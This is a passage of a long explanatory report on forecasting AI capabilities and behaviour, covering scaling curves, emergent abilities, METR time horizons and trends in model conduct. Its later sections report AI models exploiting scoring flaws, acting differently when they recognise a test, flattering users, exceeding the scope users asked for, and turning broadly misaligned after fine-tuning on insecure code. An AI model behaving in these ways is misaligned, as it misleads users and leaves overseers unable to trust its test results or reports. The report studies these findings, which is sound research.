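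The two papers also used different tests. Lourie and colleagues asked whether a simple curve described a task across the whole range of losses, while Krajewski and colleagues asked how far off the forecast was after a fairly short extrapolation. A task with an irregular curve can still pass the second test, because its score may not move far from the prediction over that distance. The 12 popular benchmarks were probably also easier cases than the 46 tasks, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that benchmarks mixing several kinds of question can produce steps or reversals in the curve.

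A developer can therefore put some trust in a direct forecast for a familiar benchmark if the larger model uses the same data and method and no more than several times the compute. There is less evidence for forecasts across larger increases in compute. Krajewski and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's average performance on programming problems, which used models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The average followed a smooth curve, but on some individual problems larger models did worse than smaller ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tried earlier formulas of this kind on harder tests such as graduate-level science or olympiad programming, which are closer to the abilities that worry governments.

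### Forecasting from the first part of a run

Hu and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict how a model's scores develop during training. They used the score histories of 144 training runs of models with up to 1 billion parameters. For a new run, the network receives the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model assigns to 256,000 pieces of validation text. It then predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

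Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curves given the true losses. Its 80% ranges were fairly well calibrated, containing 77.6% of the actual scores. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the curves.

About 90% of the reduction in error came from replacing the fixed formula with a network that learned from earlier scores. Adding the average loss to those scores didn't help, but adding the detailed probabilities reduced the error modestly further. This suggests that averaging loses useful information, which may be one reason the two-step route works poorly.

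A developer can't use the method to decide whether to start a large run, because it needs scores from the first fifth of that run. It worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters, much larger than any it was trained on, but it was always given their early scores. All 66 tasks were classification tasks, so the results may not carry over to writing code or long answers.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

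Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance up to some amount of training compute and then climb. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, is one of their examples. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while some trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better. If jumps like this are common, tests on small models could miss a dangerous ability that the next model will have.

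*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jump usually comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and the model has the same, independent chance of getting each token right. If the test gives credit only when the whole answer is correct, the model's expected score is that chance raised to the tenth power.

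| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The first two columns change steadily, but the last stays near zero for a long stretch and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens aren't independent, but the pattern resembles the published jumps.

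"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way tests are scored. On arithmetic, larger GPT-3 models showed a jump when the whole answer had to be right. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits, the improvement was smooth. Short tests had also hidden the small models' ability, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of 100. With more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

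A smoother measure is easier to forecast because it has no sudden jump. But someone who needs completely correct answers still has to convert the forecast into the share of answers that are completely correct, which remains hard to predict because the conversion magnifies small errors. In the table's example, forecasting 95% per token when the truth is 93% means predicting 60% correct answers instead of 48%.

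Other evidence suggests that changing the measure removes only some of the jumps. Wei and colleagues had already found the scoring explanation incomplete, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. Du and colleagues tested the explanation on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by measuring the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. That probability also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

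The Brier score began to improve earlier in that experiment. Du and colleagues caution that a better Brier score does not always mean a model is getting better at the task. If the squared errors for four options are added up, a model that assigns 100% probability to one random option averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75 (lower is better), even though both perform at chance. This weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' results, in which the jumps in a Google model family's performance disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, because some of the smooth improvement could have come from models becoming less overconfident.

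There is also a theoretical reason to think some thresholds are real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual design for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. The problem is artificial, so it doesn't show how often such thresholds matter in practice. But it means a forecaster can't assume that every jump in ability will disappear under a better measure.

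Researchers still disagree over what to call these cases. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under pass-or-fail scoring but grows steadily under a finer measure. Forecasting depends more on whether the finer measure starts to rise in models that the developer can afford to train. If it does, the developer can extrapolate from that rise. If every measure stays flat, the developer should say that nobody knows when the ability will appear.

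### How post-training and prompting change the score

Most of these forecasts are for models that have only been pretrained. Post-training (later stages such as reinforcement learning) can give two models with the same pretraining compute very different scores.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues predict the best score that post-training is likely to achieve. They gathered results for about 7,000 versions of models on six benchmarks and estimated, for each amount of pretraining compute, a boundary that 98% of models should score below. At 10²⁴ operations, for example, the boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard maths problems. A developer's own model will usually score lower, but a government worried about misuse may well care more about the boundary, since somebody else could improve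 the model after release.

They fitted the boundaries to older models and checked them on newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That tolerance is loose, because a boundary that 4% of models exceeded, twice the intended share, would still pass. Averaged over the six benchmarks, taking compute into account reduced the error on newer models by only about a fifth compared with one fixed boundary for all models. The check covered newer models within the same range of compute, so it doesn't show that the boundaries hold for larger ones.

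Maths was the main exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on hard maths problems rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest. On a harder version of MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of the increase may reflect longer pretraining, because the comparison held the number of parameters fixed but not the compute. Even so, a maths forecast based on the early 13-billion-parameter models would have been far too low within a few years.

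Post-training reduces a forecast's accuracy less when the developer applies the same method to every model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that pretraining loss predicts scores measured after a large amount of reinforcement learning better than scores measured before it. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, among models straight from pretraining, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less, but the boundary for post-trained models rose much more consistently with compute.

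Developers can also extrapolate the reinforcement learning itself. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a close prediction of how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn maths, based on models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. But with equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead at first because it could complete more training steps, so a short trial would have favoured the wrong model. Predicting where the improvement will end is harder. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, developers can't reliably estimate the ceiling until a run is long enough to reach it.

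A model's score also depends on how people use it. Krajewski and colleagues found that success rates on programming problems rose in a regular way with the number of attempts allowed, a pattern they could add to their formula. The formula's average error was 2.8 points on combinations of compute and attempts beyond those used to fit it. Allowing more attempts can change the score by far more than that. A model with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt would solve a problem 65% of the time if given ten attempts.

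New prompting and training methods are harder to allow for, because some help only large models. Wei and colleagues had models write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. In the models they examined, this did better than ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. One method of training models to follow instructions improved large models but made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse. Other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. A developer who had tried either technique only on small models would probably have left it out of the forecast.

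## Extending a trend in AI capability over time

Forecasting a large model's score from the scores of smaller models requires knowing how much compute the large model will use, which AI companies rarely publish. Outsiders therefore often plot the best models' results against their release dates and extend the line. This way, they don't have to predict each new training or prompting method separately, as long as such improvements keep arriving at a similar rate.

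The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Unlike a benchmark score, this length has no built-in maximum.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR first pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no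 usable human time for 29% of the tasks in the version introduced in January 2026 and relied on an expert's estimate.

METR then runs the AI model on each task, typically six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. Staff look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring and correct those marks.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In a March 2026 note on its statistical choices, METR gives a formula equivalent to

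chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The fitting software searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over an hour. A β of 0.6 roughly reproduces both figures.

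| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 71 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR found that, among tasks near GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

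### From horizons to a doubling time

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out almost 35 months later with a horizon 180 times as long, which is about seven and a half doublings, or one every 4.7 months.

A growth rate calculated from only two models can easily be misleading. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon long enough to imply a doubling every two months. METR therefore uses many models, and fits a straight line to the base-2 logarithms of their horizons against their release dates. Each doubling of the horizon adds one to the logarithm, so if the line rises by 2.8 a year, the doubling time is 365 ÷ 2.8, or about 130 days.

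*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measured the length of tasks by how long they take humans. It found that the length of tasks frontier AI models could complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is slightly more than tripling each year. The tasks they could complete with 80% reliability were about one-fifth as long, but their length followed a similar trend.

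The pace on those original tasks had already picked up by August 2025, when *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less and that the best models were outgrowing them. On the new set, METR estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days for models released since 2023 and about 89 days for those released since 2024. The horizon would grow about sevenfold in a year at the first rate and seventeenfold at the second.

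Part of this acceleration came from the new tasks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the horizons of seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new tasks. Each doubling on the old tasks corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones, so the same progress looks faster on the new tasks. If that held for every model, a doubling time of 130.8 days on the new tasks would be about 158 days on the old. The change of tasks would then explain about a third of the drop from seven months. The rest would reflect faster progress and a later starting year, since the seven-month figure covers models back to 2019.

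That split is rough, because with only seven models the equivalent doubling time on the old tasks could be anywhere from 134 to 182 days. Costa estimates that METR would need to measure about 31 models on both versions to detect a 10% change of scale reliably. A forecaster who combines old and new horizons in one trend line without such a check may mistake the effect of a different test for a change in AI capability.

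### A worked date from early 2026

Suppose someone in early 2026 wanted to know when AI would reach a horizon of 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks. The longest horizon at the time was Opus 4.6's 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports. The number of doublings still needed was

log₂(160 ÷ 12) = 3.74.

Multiplying by the doubling time gives 489 days at the slower rate and 333 at the faster one. The table starts from 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released the model, and includes the same calculation for both ends of the interval.

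| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 130.8 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 4.92 | 643 days (November 2027) | 438 days (April 2027) |
| 12 hours | 3.74 | 489 days (June 2027) | 333 days (January 2027) |
| 66 hours | 1.28 | 167 days (July 2026) | 114 days (May 2026) |

The starting point matters more here than the doubling time, though people who quote such forecasts tend to argue about the doubling time. Choosing the slower rate delays the central date by 156 days. At that rate, moving the starting point from the top of its interval to the bottom delays the date by 476 days.

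The range from 114 to 643 days isn't a 95% interval for the date. It is too narrow because it treats both doubling times as exact and assumes that the trend continues. But it is also too wide, since it allows for a true horizon of 66 hours, which would have meant nearly four doublings in the two and a half months since Opus 4.5. The earlier trend makes that very unlikely. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by starting from the line fitted to many models instead of from the newest model alone.

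### The newest measurements and the ceiling of the test

METR could not have confirmed a horizon of 160 hours on the tasks behind this forecast, because none of them was longer than 30 hours. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. A statistician who works with METR also estimated that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions.

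METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account from the news site The Information that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days.

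The forecast from early 2026, which started from 12 hours in February, implied a horizon on 20 November of about 55 hours at the slower rate and 113 hours at the faster one. A working week of 40 hours is closer to the slower forecast. The comparison is loose because GPT-6 Astra came out before the report and METR had added much longer tasks. But the two dates in the bottom row of the table were evidently too early, at least for the models that METR tested. Going from 40 hours to 160 would take two doublings, or about seven months at the latest rate.

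Longer tasks may also change what the horizon means. Cotra points out that one person has to keep a whole one-hour debugging job in mind, but a team can usually split a month-long project into parts. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects by dividing them up. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without a matching increase in the underlying ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a large project well is itself a long task.

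### How far a horizon depends on statistical choices

Small changes in the analysis can change the estimate of a long time horizon by hours. When METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edit improved its record. The formula predicts that a strong model will pass almost every very easy task, so a few failures on such tasks flatten the best-fit curve, and it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the estimated horizon.

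METR examined several other choices that an analyst could reasonably have made.

| Analysis of the Opus 4.6 results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% shorter |
| Use a different shape of curve | Up to 35% shorter |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
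| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The errors in task lengths are large. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably ones whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR adjusted for this with another extrapolation. It added more noise to the data, measured how the horizon changed, and projected the pattern back to zero noise. METR considers the result very uncertain.

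METR found that the drop without public tasks came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. For example, Opus 4.6 passed one of these every time, while Opus 4.5 had never passed it. This could mean that the model had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks elsewhere, so METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

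METR argues that nearly all these alternatives stay within its published interval, and that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of formula. This is a fair defence, but most of the alternatives shift the estimate in the same direction. Starting from 7 hours 11 minutes would add 97 days to the time the slower forecast takes to reach 160 hours.

The doubling time is much more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, so this correction moves them in the opposite direction from those in METR's note.

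This pattern makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. But forecasting a date also requires the line's level. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by about 157 days at the slower rate. ErnestScribbler also points out that METR may have given harder tasks to more capable people, a bias that could change the slope. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this.

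### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for the models and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time.

The curve relating task length to difficulty for AI was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A 30-minute task in METR's collection was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. The curve also predicted success on tasks that weren't used to fit it better than a version of METR's method did.

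The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. When they plotted the models' underlying ability without converting it to human time, the results nearly matched METR's horizons after rescaling. METR's line may therefore indicate general software ability better than it indicates the exact length of task a model can do.

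This makes extrapolation less certain, because nobody knew about the flat stretch until models had passed through it, and there could be another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, beyond 30 hours. A model's progress could then appear to speed up or stall while its ability improved at a constant rate.

### Which curve to extend

A straight line on a logarithmic scale is only one way to continue the trend. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. One was METR's steady exponential, with a doubling time of 4.3 months. Two allowed growth to speed up, and the fourth levelled off. All four fitted the existing data about equally well.

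Moss compared forecasts from a steady exponential curve with those from an accelerating one, and they differed more the further ahead they went. The average forecast dates for reaching a horizon of one month were ten months apart. For a horizon of 125 years, they were 31 months apart, with the steady curve giving July 2032 and the accelerating curve giving December 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reached either horizon.

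A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would favour the steady exponential or a slightly accelerating curve. Moss then added the older models and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although a single smooth curve fitted a visible bend in the trend poorly. METR also says on its page that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects curves that level off because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because tiny changes in the early data lead to very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it also means the data can't rule one out.

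The choice of curve makes little difference to a forecast one or two doublings ahead, but a large difference to one ten doublings ahead. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that put recent growth at about tenfold a year, included a scenario in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026. The doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months, so that slowdown had apparently not begun.

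### From test tasks to ordinary work

Even an accurate forecast of the 50% horizon is of little use for predicting performance on work that needs to be right most of the time. Moss originally argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones pull down average success. METR researchers answered that their curve already reflects this variation, since they fit it to attempts at all the tasks together. Moss admitted misdescribing the method but still doubted that it gave the right average. The statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Because these estimates differ so much, a forecaster should treat any date for 80% success as much less certain than one for 50%.

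Another dispute is over what the tasks represent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated 80% horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This shows how wrong a reader could be to treat a forecast for test tasks as a forecast for everyday research. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, because the companies' tasks differ from METR's.

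METR itself gives similar warnings. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while much real work involves other people and vague goals. The professionals it times know no more about a project than a new employee would, so they take longer than someone familiar with the project. In METR's follow-up work, AI performance was substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

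### Missing figures for compute

We can't use a trend over time to predict what would happen if companies stopped increasing their spending on compute. An analyst would need both the training compute and the horizon of many models to predict that. Costa looked for both figures for a selection of 62 systems and found them for only seven. Nineteen of the 27 closed models had no public estimate of compute, and METR had not measured the horizon of any of the 35 models with downloadable weights.

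The seven that remain are a poor sample because they come from a few companies and a limited period. Companies also decide what to disclose. Every closed model from 2026 in Costa's selection lacked an estimate, so the data are least complete for the models that matter most to a forecast.

The estimates that exist may also be wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Anyone who plots ability against inflated estimates will conclude that a given ability takes more compute than it does, and may expect rivals with less compute to reach it later than they will.

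Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the collection came from METR. Those 52 results share tasks and methods, so they aren't independent. Costa directs this criticism at the field, which has too few long-running programmes, and credits METR with documenting its limitations well enough to make the audit possible.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the main alternative to METR's trend. Like METR's method, it estimates each model's ability from its success on tasks of differing difficulty. It doesn't convert the result into human time, which lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks but, as Nguyen and Fithian note, makes the index harder to interpret. A score of 170, for example, is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

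The index is a useful check on METR's trend because it covers much more than software. It accelerated in April 2024, at about the same time as METR's trend, so METR's choice of tasks is unlikely to be the only reason time horizons began growing faster. The two aren't fully independent, however, since both measure models from the same few companies.

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the existing trend and five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points was about four months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new score within days. One or two high scores are weak evidence that the trend has become steeper, but they are some evidence against a slowdown.

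Anthropic's unreleased models give stronger signs of acceleration. With public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of the company, which found that progress since October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before on a version of the index that included internal models. METR's overall estimate was that the pace had roughly doubled, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the finding.

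Some forecasters use a model's benchmark scores to predict its time horizon. In April 2026, before METR had published a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted a horizon of 16 hours from the close relation between combined benchmark scores and horizons in 14 earlier models. METR added an early version of Mythos to its chart in May, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. The forecast was exactly at that limit, so METR's tasks could not reliably show whether it was much too low.

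### A forecast with a backtest

Few forecasts from time trends come with a test of the method, but *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) includes one. It backtests six methods on 38 language models, then uses a two-step method for its main forecasts. This method first predicts a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating.

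One of their targets was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems from public software projects. They forecast that by the beginning of 2026, AI models with simple tools would solve 54% of the problems and the best specialised systems would solve 87%. At that point, models with simple tools had reached about 74%, 20 points above the forecast. The best published score was about 81%, six points below the forecast for specialised systems.

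The method came fairly close on the best score but badly overestimated the advantage of specialised systems, predicting a gap of 33 points when the real one was about 7. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for models that do more computing while answering. The backtest could not have revealed this problem because it used a leaderboard of mostly exam-style questions and models that predated this extra computing.

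## Predicting how later models will behave

AI models' abilities have grown, but their conduct has not followed a steady trend from one generation to the next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's models produced hateful content that the company forbids. Per 100,000 ChatGPT replies, the rate was 11.4 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. Anyone who expected each change to continue in the next model would have been wrong about the direction both times.

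A model's conduct depends on training choices, which developers can change between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users asked for in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. For the next generation, OpenAI made changes ranging from the pretraining data to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning. It then reported that the new model, GPT-6 Astra, was better at staying within its authorised scope.

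The behaviours that matter may be too rare for an ordinary test to catch. If a model gets through 1,000 test queries without a failure, its failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At a billion queries a day, that would be three million failures a day. A capable model may also act differently when it recognises a test, so good behaviour in the test may not carry over to real use.

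Showing that a behaviour can occur is much easier than estimating how often it will. One clear example is enough to show that it can, even if it comes from a contrived test, but estimating its frequency takes a large sample of cases that resemble real use.

### Trends across model size

In 2022, Perez and colleagues used automatically generated tests to compare models of different sizes. Larger models more often repeated the answer that the user preferred, which researchers call sycophancy (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes the same trend in Google's PaLM models on questions of opinion, such as politics. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion one, and by another 10.0% from there to the 540-billion one. These figures are based on how often the models were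 sycophantic, but only on test questions in which the user states a view first.

Model size was not the only cause of sycophancy, so extending this trend to later models would have been risky. Training the PaLM models to follow instructions made all of them more sycophantic, while further training on simple artificial examples made them less so. Developers also respond to complaints. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and later used a training reward aimed at reducing sycophancy, according to a document cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026).

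"Sycophancy" also covers behaviours with different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five lineages at successive stages of training. Every model that had only been pretrained deferred to claims in its prompt. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every post-trained model. Extrapolating from pretrained models alone, even across many sizes, would have missed this second behaviour.

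The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that it drew 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. In one winning task, the model had to repeat sentences exactly, including any mistakes. Small models usually copied a misspelt word, while larger ones more often corrected it, perhaps because they had a stronger tendency to predict normal sentences. Most of the winning tasks test ability more than conduct, but this one also concerns conduct, because a model that corrects the mistake is ignoring an instruction.

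Many of these trends soon reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest used about five times the compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance kept falling on only four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and improved throughout on one. A forecaster who had extended the contest's downward trends to the largest PaLM model would have been wrong about seven of the 11 tasks.

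Wei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that such tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. Suppose someone adds the word "not" to an ordinary quiz question. A small model does no better than chance. A medium-sized model can answer the original question and gives that answer, which is now wrong, while a large enough model takes the "not" into account. Performance often recovered only partly, and on several tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

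Performance can also improve with model size and then decline, as it did on a task about resisting instructions planted in the text. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that results from small models may not show even the direction of a trend in larger ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models do worse when they use more computing to answer.

Researchers disagree about how models' ability to tell a test from real use changes with size, which matters for all behavioural testing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and argued that this ability grows with size according to a power law. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked at more sizes within particular families and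 found no such law. The measure was how well a signal inside the model separated tests from real use, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Google's Gemma 2 family, it fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose, fell and partly recovered. The two studies used different families, so both could be right about their own models, but a developer can't assume that either pattern will hold for a new model.

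### Small models given a fault on purpose

Another approach is to use small model organisms, the deliberately flawed models described earlier, as stand-ins for large models. Emergent misalignment is the best-studied example. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it began to give violent or power-seeking answers to questions unrelated to code.

The discovery showed that the fault can occur, but its measured frequency depended on the questions asked. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions picked because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports the fault with other kinds of harmful training data, with reinforcement learning, and in models that had no safety training.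 Turner and colleagues produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, so studying it takes little compute.

Schreiber and Goldstein then measured how the fault changes with model size. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The table shows how much lower the models trained on insecure code scored. The figures for the open models are averages over two training runs.

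| Model | Parameters | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | About 200 billion (estimate) | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | Near 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.0 (score rose) |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a statistically significant drop in both runs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between model size and the drop was 0.67, and it came mainly from the models above 200 billion parameters. A developer who had tried this training only on small models would probably have predicted no problem. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones were, if anything, less misaligned, although that result was not statistically significant.

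Training data can matter as much as model size. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they trained became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. They also cite Chua and colleagues, who found no misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on insecure code, but about 42% misalignment after training on medical data. The 8-billion-parameter version showed between 0 and 9% after the medical training.

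The form of the fault also varied. After training on insecure code, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model became less truthful on a test of common misconceptions but showed no significant broader misalignment. A developer who checked the small model only for hostile answers would have missed the drop in truthfulness.

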